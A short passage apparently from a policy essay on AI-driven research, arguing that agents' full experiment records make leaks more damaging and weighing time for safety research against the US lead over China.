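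AI agents may reduce the share of know-how that is tacit. An agent that runs thousands of experiments can leave a complete record of them, including the failures that a human researcher would remember but never write down. A thief who copied that record would get much of what he would once have had to learn from an experienced colleague, and his own agents could help him turn it into working code. A leak would then do more damage, which would strengthen the argument for guarding files and weaken the one for restricting people. This is a prediction, however, and the trials with beginners in biology laboratories suggest that good answers from a model do not always lead to success in practice.

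People who mainly fear that a rival state will use automated research have reason to want secrecy and chip controls, while those who mainly fear that domestic companies will lose control of it have reason to want duties imposed on those companies. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to weigh time for safety research against keeping a lead over the rival. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the America First Policy Institute puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so an American slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or its laboratories ran short of chips.
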